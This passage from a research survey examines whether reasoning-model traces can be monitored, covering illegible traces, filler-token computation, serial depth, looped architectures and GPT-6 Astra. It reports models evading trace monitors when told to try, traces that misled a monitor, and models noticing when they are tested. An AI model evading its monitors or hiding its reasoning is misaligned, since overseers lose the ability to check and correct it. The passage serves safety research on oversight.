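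The researchers then tested whether other models could find these steps by reading the trace. They gave some models, the judges, only instructions, and trained others, the critics, on measured values from 80 per cent of five problem sets. They scored each model by how well it ranked the important steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect model would not score 1, because the labels come from random continuations and are therefore noisy. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling at roughly 0.5 to 0.65 by using half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half.

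The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but its score was one-ninth of the ceiling on the familiar problem sets and one-sixth on a new one. Training helped a great deal when the model's answer was wrong, raising critics' scores to about 0.3 on familiar problems, roughly half the ceiling. When the answer was right, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10.

The same difference appears if a critic may pick only the 0.5 per cent of steps it considers most important. The table shows how many of those picks really were consequential:

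| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 2% | about 2% |
| Critics, familiar problem sets | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Critics, new problem set | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Noise ceiling, familiar set | about 61% | 72% |
| Noise ceiling, new set | about 62% | 56% |

(These ceilings are conservative, so a critic can slightly exceed them.)

The success on wrong answers may come partly from a shortcut. In many of those responses, the consequential step was the one that stated the final answer, which a critic can recognise without understanding the mathematics. Mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that made a solution work.

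The text may still contain the information, since larger judges did better and none had more than 32 billion parameters. But larger critics did not do much better than small ones, which suggests that reading ability was not the only limit. At least for these small models, someone who understands every sentence of a correct solution may have little idea where the model's chances of success changed.

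### Likely to be right from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer through whole responses. They counted a response as "high throughout" if this probability was confidently above 50 per cent from the first step to the last. Turning on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised the share of these responses from 24 to 61 per cent. With thinking off, the share was 25 per cent for the smallest of three models and 39 per cent for the largest.

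They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly by ensuring that problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The figures don't quite show this. Every continuation includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high value at the first step means the model will probably work out the answer, not that it already has it. Similarly, someone good at long division is likely to get the right answer but still has to do the division. Probes that find the answer in the activations before the trace ends are better evidence that a model has already settled on it.

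The 61 per cent may also be too high, because the researchers saved computing time by leaving out thinking responses of more than 600 steps. These were about a fifth of the total and were probably on harder problems. The result does support the view that thinking mode made the model reliable on more problems, rather than producing more dramatic recoveries halfway through.

Wrong answers developed differently. Even with thinking on, in only about 12 per cent of incorrect responses was the model likely to give its eventual wrong answer from the first step. In 59 per cent, the probability of that answer rose gradually over several steps, which gives a monitor something in the trace to detect.

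Adding a hint removed most of this development. On 100 questions about everyday moral conflicts, 58 per cent of responses without a hint contained a consequential step, compared with 15 per cent of responses with one. The hint stayed in the prompt for every continuation and usually settled the answer at once, so even a step that mentioned the hint did not change the answer.

### Traces that stop making sense

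The geometry trace is easy to read, even if it is hard to see which steps mattered. Some models have written traces that nobody can follow. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, with the answer options removed. GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, giving clear text a 1 and condensed text about a 3. Traces that scored above 5 were hard to monitor, and those at 7 or 8 consisted almost entirely of unrelated words and scraps of other languages, with an occasional relevant term.

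Ten of the models were reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote illegible traces but returned to coherent language for the final answer. The six Claude models' traces stayed legible. The garbled traces usually started clearly and got worse. In one about a chemical reaction, "benzyne" turned into "benz Sibelius" before the sentences fell apart. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause.

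To find out whether the garbled parts mattered, Jose cut QwQ's traces where the illegibility score reached 6 and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36 per cent. This suggests the later part of the trace was useful, but the cut also removed any clear text after the first garbled passage and gave the model less time to work, so the loss can't be attributed to the garbled words alone.

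A second test compared 100 responses to each question to see whether QwQ did better when its trace was more legible. On some questions it did better with more legible traces, and on others with less legible ones. The average correlation was 0.06, which would account for less than half a per cent of the variation. Even if QwQ made some use of the garbled text, there was no sign that it had found a better way to reason than plain language.

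Jose favoured the explanation that reinforcement learning rewards whole responses, so training can reinforce strange words that happen to accompany successful reasoning, even though they don't express any of it. The words might still prompt the model to continue computing.

### A different host for the same model

R1's results depended on which company hosted it. Many companies host open-weight models, and each chooses its own hardware and settings. In the post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that all the requests in Jose's main R1 experiment had gone to one host, Targon. Nostalgebraist then ran the same code on the same 100 questions with another host, Novita, again sampling each question three times.

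| R1's responses | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Illegibility score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita traces scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none of them meaningfully illegible. R1's better accuracy on Novita suggests that Targon's version was damaged. If Novita had hidden or suppressed a useful private language, R1 should have done worse there.

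The original data also contained fewer garbled traces that reached the right answer than one might expect. Of the 60 responses that scored at least 7, 42 were wrong. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, 78 per cent of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's.

In a reply to the post, Jose accepted that the R1 results came from a bad setup and that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. Jose still found the tests of whether models used illegible text interesting and thought, without much confidence, that the QwQ results probably depended less on the host. Jose also mentioned criticism that the grader had given high illegibility scores to some text that was merely hard to follow.

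The dispute isn't quite over. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose had earlier seen illegible traces from other hosts, though fewer at a low temperature, which makes a model choose more likely words. But *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that the effect was difficult to reproduce in open models and that model judges are limited in what they can detect.

According to the same post, researchers have also observed illegible traces in OpenAI models. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics. Several setups, especially those with a high temperature, produced high accuracy along with nonsensical tokens in the traces. So a model can write nonsense and still reach the right answer, but Jose's figures for R1 provide little evidence of how often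 this happens in a properly configured model.

### Dots instead of reasoning

A trace made only of dots is the extreme case, since it has no content. The dots can still help because the network runs all its layers at every position. Ten dots between the question and the answer give the model ten more positions where it can compute and store results.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens, such as repeated dots. In the main task, the model sees a list of digit groups and must say whether the digits of any three groups add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three groups add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

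One way to solve this is to add every pair and look for a third group that completes it. The pair 73 and 27 gives 90, and 10 completes it. The model can add a different pair at each dot, all at the same time, and look for the third group in the next layer. A list of 12 groups has 66 pairs but 220 sets of three.

A small model with 34 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions that divided the problem into independent pairs. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use them. Pfau and colleagues also explain that dots can't replace all written reasoning, because they let a model do more work in parallel but don't let it feed the result of one full pass through the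 layers into the next.

At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens. Some later models do, without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as how old Mozart was when he died, plus 93. When dots, counting or the alphabet came before the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions rose from 54 to about 72 per cent. On systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent, and Kimi K2's rose from 18 to 36 per cent. Filler before the question didn't help. A newer version, Kimi K2.5, also benefited when it wrote the filler itself.

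The researchers could often read the models' intermediate steps at the dots. Using the logit lens, they found the two facts needed for an addition at different positions, followed in late layers by their sum. When a model answered wrongly, both facts were present but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. A procedure that used the lens and a language-model judge recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, without being given them in advance.

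To check that the models used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the results stored at the dots in one question into another question that had the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The trace is empty but the activations are readable, at least on tasks chosen because they divide into clear steps.

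### How common the benefit is

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with several operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. They used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler for every problem. The results below show accuracy without and with the filler.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
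| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but the researchers could not insert the filler into its responses themselves, so the gain may reflect which responses they could count. GPT-5.5 already got nearly everything right without filler.

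Filler can improve accuracy without hidden reasoning about the question. On one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the filler helped even when the researchers prevented it from receiving any information from the earlier text, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, Qwen3.5-397B stopped giving short answers, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

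The gains from filler tokens are also narrow. *Think Fast* (2026) found that filler tokens had almost no effect on average across many benchmarks. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately, which suggests that the repeated text was more useful to them than the extra token positions. Baherwani and colleagues report that filler tokens helped much less than ordinary written reasoning on the same problems. Filler tokens show that some computation can happen without a readable trace, but they are a poor substitute for one on most tasks.

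### Explanation, stored state or text without reliable meaning

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading a trace as stored state, meaning the information a process needs to continue. The most natural reading is that the trace explains how the model reached its answer. The paper compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The person would write down useful results but not every thought behind them, and might use private abbreviations.

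Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones, by multiplying them in pairs from the two ends and adding the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers, but they don't show these multiplications. They don't show which method it used either, because a program using a different formula, which multiplies 14 by 18/6 to get 42, would write the same sequence. A third program could add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract it again when reading. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took those numbers literally would be wrong about all of them.

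This reading fits several findings better than the first. A trace can help produce the answer and still leave out a hint, because the model may not need to write the hint down again. It also explains how Claude could leave its rough estimate of 36 + 59 out of its written account. But the whiteboard comparison makes filler tokens look more mysterious than they are. A dot stores nothing new, but the model can compute at that position and use the result later. Levy and colleagues allow for this, noting that every extra token slightly increases the model's capacity, whatever its content.

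Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and object to the terms "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces", which suggest that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take and show what happens inside the model. They consider the terms dangerous because they mislead people about what models are and how to use them, and lead to questionable research. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

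Those studies show that a trace doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean, but they don't show that traces normally mean nothing. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 solve systems of equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. In that task, the written numbers meant what a reader would take them to mean, with no shift by 10. The critics in Du and colleagues' study also used the text to find many of the steps that led to wrong answers.

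Stored state is therefore the best general description of the three, because it covers both cases. The state is often in plain English. Levy and colleagues go too far in saying without qualification that traces are not faithful explanations, since the hint experiments found large differences between models and tasks. Whether a particular trace also works as an explanation has to be tested.

### Why legibility scores are still high

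Emmons and colleagues scored five reasoning models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the scores were:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No trace scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The grader took marks off for circular or convoluted reasoning, and R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. Gaps in coverage were a little more common than problems with legibility. Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step or claimed to remember a result from a textbook, and some of R1's traces left out most of the calculations.

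The host probably explains most of the apparent conflict between R1's score and Jose's results. Emmons and colleagues also scored only responses with correct answers, because a model failing a hard task may write confused text for that reason alone. This filter would have removed 42 of Jose's 60 most garbled R1 responses.

This result doesn't conflict with that of Du and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Coverage measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the trace. A 300-step response that contains a complete derivation gets full marks, even if the model was almost certain to reach the answer from the start and even if nobody can tell which step helped most. The scoring doesn't penalise dead ends or length.

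The rubric gives a trace of dots 0 for coverage, so the scores would reveal a model that reasoned while writing only dots, but not one that wrote out a sound derivation and used the same positions for some other computation. Pfau and colleagues point out that any text can serve as filler if it takes little computation to produce. Emmons and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing tasks hard enough that the model should need to write its reasoning down, so their results are best taken as evidence about such tasks.

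They also acknowledge that the scores could be too high for traces outside benchmarks, which might be unreadable in ways the grader has never seen. A capable grader may fill in a missing step without noticing that a human reader could not. They advise developers not to train models on these scores, because a model could learn to write traces that satisfy the grader but are no easier to monitor.

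## GPT-6 Astra and computation between written words

A reasoning trace is most informative to a monitor when the model could not have done the task without writing it. Whether the model needs the trace depends partly on how much it can compute between written tokens. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and press reports described an architecture that lets a model do more computation before each token.

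### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue that in an ordinary transformer, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through written tokens. The reason is the order in which the layers work. Write h(t, l) for the activations at token t after layer l. Each layer computes them from the layer below, at the same token and the earlier ones:

h(t, l) = a function of h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1)

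Information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but it can't move down. Suppose a model with 64 layers computes a result at layer 40 while processing the fifth token. Layer 41 can use that result at the sixth token, but layer 3 can't use it at any later token unless the model first writes a token that depends on it, because a written token is processed from the first layer up.

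A chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token can be at most about 64 layers long. A prompt of 100,000 words lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't make the longest chain any longer. Writing tokens removes this limit for the answer as a whole. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of about 64,000 layers, though the chain must pass through a token at least once every 64 layers.

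Each token also conveys little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, whereas an activation vector holds thousands of numbers. The model can look up activations it stored for earlier tokens, so a new token doesn't have to carry everything, but these lookups too only pass information from lower layers to higher ones.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. To add 100 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. Some chains of dependent steps also have shortcuts. Doubling a number x and adding 1, a hundred times over, gives 2¹⁰⁰x + 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, so a model that had learned this formula would need far fewer than a hundred steps. The number of layers therefore isn't a measure of how much of a person's reasoning fits between two tokens.

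Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its reasoning trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this trace by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. People have observed that traces are readable in models that learned to write from human text, but some reasoning models produce garbled ones.

They also list several gaps in the argument. A trace can contain harmless reasoning that the model needs while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. A new architecture could also allow longer chains of reasoning without text.

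### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is one such architecture. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. If a 64-layer model makes three passes through all its layers, the longest chain of computation without text grows from 64 to 192 layers. Usually only a block of layers repeats. With 8 layers before the block, 48 in it and 8 after it, three passes through the block give a chain of 8 + 3 × 48 + 8 = 160 layers.

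Looping is attractive because it gives a model more depth without more weights to store. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, a report for the business magazine *Fortune*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A looped model can still write a reasoning trace one token at a time, doing more computation before each token, so Kahn goes too far in writing that the final answer is the only natural language such a model produces.

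Other designs drop the tokens. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input instead of a token. A thousand such steps in a 64-layer model would make a chain of 64,000 layers with no readable text in between.

### Opaque serial depth

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, a measure that covers all these designs. It is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something interpretable, such as written text. Redwood Research has developed a version with stricter rules about what counts as text.

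Under Redwood's rules, a model's output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images. The model may not use extra symbols that it did not learn this way, and developers may not alter it to treat its tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded activations. They also may not train it by passing gradients back through the tokens, as they do through ordinary layers. Gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, could push the tokens towards meanings that no person would recognise.

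To avoid arguments about what counts as a layer, Redwood imagines the model as a circuit of simple parts, each of which combines two 32-bit values into one. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, activation vectors of d numbers and a text of n tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. With 64 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504. Making the text eight times as long raises the result to 5,696, an increase of 3.5 per cent, so the prompt's length matters a little, but far less than the number of layers.

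For the other designs, Redwood multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of passes that text does not interrupt. In this example:

| System | Layers without text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, however long its trace | 64 | 5,500 |
| Several such models that exchange written notes | 64 | 5,500 |
| Looped transformer, three full passes | 192 | 16,500 |
| 1,000 steps of the COCONUT kind | 64,000 | 5,500,000 |

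According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, whereas monitorability tests can only be run on a finished model and their results depend on the choice of tasks.

The measure can be misleadingly low or high. Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes it, even if the trace becomes illegible, so a model can have a low depth and a useless trace. Redwood also regards the high value for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a flaw in its definition of the measure, because the value comes from long chains of very small computations.

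### When stored activations break the limit

Multiplying by the number of passes assumes that each new token starts from the bottom. Some looped models break this assumption because of how they save memory. A transformer stores some of each token's activations for use in processing later tokens. A looped model would normally store a separate set for every pass, but it can instead reuse the same space.

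Suppose a model makes ten passes for each token but has room to store only five sets of results. Pass 6 then overwrites what pass 1 stored. When the model processes the next token, its first pass reads the first set, which now holds results from the previous token's sixth pass. The model can build on these results up to its own sixth pass, then store the outcome for the token after that. The chain of computation grows by about five passes with every token, or about 5,000 passes over 1,000 tokens, although no token gets more than ten.

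Geiping and colleagues, who built a looped research model called Huginn in 2025, describe a scheme of this kind and note that it makes the computation deeper than the number of passes. The chain of computation still needs tokens to run across, but they could be meaningless, such as a row of dots. In ordinary transformers, only text can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones, but this design doesn't have that limit. A developer who states only the number of passes per token has therefore not ruled out very long chains. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way.

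### What people said about Astra's design

In the week of Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the report for causing undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to give more details of the architecture later. He also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

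If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented number), Astra's longest chain would be at most 200. That would be a modest change if Pachocki was counting the longest chain over a whole text. He didn't specify this in his statement, or how Astra stores its activations, so anything more exact about the number of passes is a guess.

One can argue that only total depth matters for monitoring. A 32-layer model that runs twice has as long a chain of computation as a 64-layer model that runs once, and is arguably more limited because both passes use the same weights. Redwood accepts the comparison when the totals match, and gives the example of replacing 120 layers with two passes through 60. On this view, any reason the press reports gave to worry about Astra would apply equally to a somewhat deeper ordinary model.

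The case against looping concerns future models. Developers have made ordinary transformers deeper only gradually, because doing so means training a larger and slower model. With a looped model, they can in principle train with a few passes and use more later. Redwood estimates that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Several of the experts Kahn quotes were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

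Total depth does seem to be the right quantity to compare, but Kokotajlo's concern that it will now rise faster remains. That depends partly on whether extra passes keep improving large models. If they soon stop helping, developers will have little reason to add them.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace, which made its traces less useful to monitors. The overview lists this among the seven most important points about the release. It also reports that Astra could sometimes escape OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model could hide reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

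OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements behind these statements. In the main tests, nobody asked Astra to hide anything. Astra did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets 0 because it clears nothing.

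Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they left out evidence the monitors needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length from the two models, most of the gap disappeared.

OpenAI added a patient's opinion to one set of health questions, which shifted Astra's answers. The traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion, much like traces in hint tests that don't mention the hint. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's hint study, by contrast, the answers left out hints more often than the traces did. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers scored higher than they had on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes part of this increase to faults in the tests.

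The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also found Astra's traces more compressed than those of earlier models. The traces were generally understandable but contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries that outside users rely on were missing.

### Half an hour of mathematics without a trace

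OpenAI and AISI found that Astra could do much more than its predecessors without a written reasoning trace. OpenAI prevented the model from reasoning in writing and included tasks that required an immediate number, so that it couldn't work through the problem in its answer. AISI used mathematics competition problems to measure each model's time horizon, which is the time humans need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

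That is an 8.6-fold increase between two successive models. AISI warns that the figure for Astra may be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. But even a much smaller increase would change what a monitor can rely on a trace to show. Korbak and colleagues predicted that as models reasoned better in their activations, fewer tasks would require them to write out their reasoning. A monitor can still rely on the trace when a problem would take a person several days, but not when it would take ten minutes.

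These results are hard to explain by depth alone. If Pachocki is right, Astra's longest chain is less than twice as long as GPT-4's, while its horizon is more than eight times that of a far more recent model. The comparison is loose, because ability need not rise in proportion to depth, and some kinds of problem may require only a few more steps. Still, depth limits what a model can do between tokens, and Astra may have used its layers better.

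AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitors in practice, and it had too little time to test the model as an agent with tools. OpenAI was still confident in releasing Astra because, in its alignment tests, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI regards monitoring as an additional layer of protection, not a substitute for a well-aligned model. It said it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carried over to new situations.

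### Control over the trace

A trace is better evidence of a model's reasoning if the model can't easily shape it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published earlier in 2026, reports a test of this ability on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction in between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of their traces, often noting in the trace that they were failing. OpenAI regarded this as good news because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either.

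Longer traces are harder to control, so the system card compares traces of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the scores were:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Six months earlier, OpenAI's researchers had found that reinforcement learning reduced control. In one small open model, the control score fell by more than 90% during training. But Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why. The company was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them, and quite confident that architecture changes were not the cause.

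OpenAI found that models' control over their reasoning traces rose along with their ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. A plausible explanation is that an instruction to write differently interferes with a model's work if it needs the words as working memory, but not if it can do the work in its activations. Both increases would then come from models doing more of their reasoning in activations, though a correlation across models can't establish that.

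The score is also only a proxy for the danger, because a model that can shape its trace to follow a harmless instruction would not necessarily do so to deceive anyone.

In November 2026, OpenAI followed this up with a study of how its training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study found that newer models could increasingly solve hard tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps. OpenAI linked this loss of transparency to the models' growing ability, their architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at getting past monitors, so the researchers treated properties like this as indirect signs of risk.

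The mention of architecture need not contradict the September system card, in which OpenAI ruled out architecture only as a cause of the rise in control. The November finding concerned transparency more broadly. The mention is harder to reconcile with Pachocki's earlier expectation that monitoring would get more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Redwood said the cause of Astra's lower monitorability was unclear, but considered the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

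Инк cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computation. A company that answers millions of requests pays for every token, so it has a reason to prefer models that write less.

### Perplexity and what a model does silently

Another possible cause is better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success is perplexity. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the loss already used to compare byte and subword models, averaged over all the tokens of a text, and lower values mean better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models, on the company's current main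 evaluation data. Assuming natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and more than 45 per cent for the right token.

Such small differences can matter for silent reasoning because a model in pretraining has to make each prediction without first writing out any steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 to 1959 in its activations to predict the year of a journal volume. A model that gets better at predictions like this is, in effect, getting better at reasoning between tokens. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that a reasoning trace lets a model do more without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity should therefore be a better indicator of what a model can do silently than of what it can do with a long trace.

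The timing roughly fits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which made reasoning traces more important. Perplexity then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and Astra's jump in silent mathematics came during that fall.

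This is suggestive, but two trends across a few models are weak evidence of causation. The early models also used a different tokenizer, which can shift the values, and OpenAI's evaluation set is small and drawn from its own code. Perplexity also does not rule out an effect of architecture, since extra passes through the layers could themselves improve predictions.

Pachocki still proposes common safety limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to trace monitors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that he expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse. One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it before teaching a model to reason in writing. But perplexity scores are not directly comparable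 across different data and tokenizers, so companies would first have to agree on a shared test.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

In a review of the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both the trace and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz expects that trace monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, and sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to prevent this.

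The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes all the monitorability results harder to interpret, because they come from tests. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, gives figures from another OpenAI study in November. In one test, models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding tool, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent. These figures count only written suspicions, and a model that can do more without a trace may also leave more suspicions unwritten.

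Exame also describes an AISI experiment from the GPT-6.2 system card in which the trace seems to have misled the monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the increase in misses. AISI says models from the same family may share blind spots. That could account for many misses, but it would explain the increase only if the monitor was also too ready to accept a related model's reasons for its actions.

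## Putting activations into words

If a model does more of its work between written tokens, a monitor can try to read its activations instead of its text. Activations are lists of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers have looked for ways to turn them into text. The simplest methods produce a ranked list of single words, while the most ambitious train a language model to describe activations in whole sentences.

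### The logit lens

A transformer's output step already turns activations into words, by scoring the last vector against every token. In 2020, nostalgebraist, who later reran the tests of R1's garbled traces, described what happens if one applies this step to earlier layers too. For an activation vector h from any layer, this "logit lens" gives

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here W is the model's output table, which has one row for each token. The function norm rescales h as the model does before its output step, and softmax turns the scores, called logits, into probabilities.

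In an invented example that leaves out the rescaling, a model has two-number activations and three tokens. The rows of W are (0, 2) for "spider", (2, 0) for "Tuesday" and (−1, −1) for "the". If the activation is (0, 1), the scores are 2, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The activation is read as "spider", even if several layers remain before the model produces any output.

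This works because each layer adds its results to a running total, so vectors in the later layers already resemble the final one. The resemblance is weaker in earlier layers, where the lens often produces unrelated words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) still found the lens quite useful in their study of Anthropic's Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Brauer and colleagues used it to find the intermediate values that DeepSeek V3 computed while writing dots.

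### Labels for learned features

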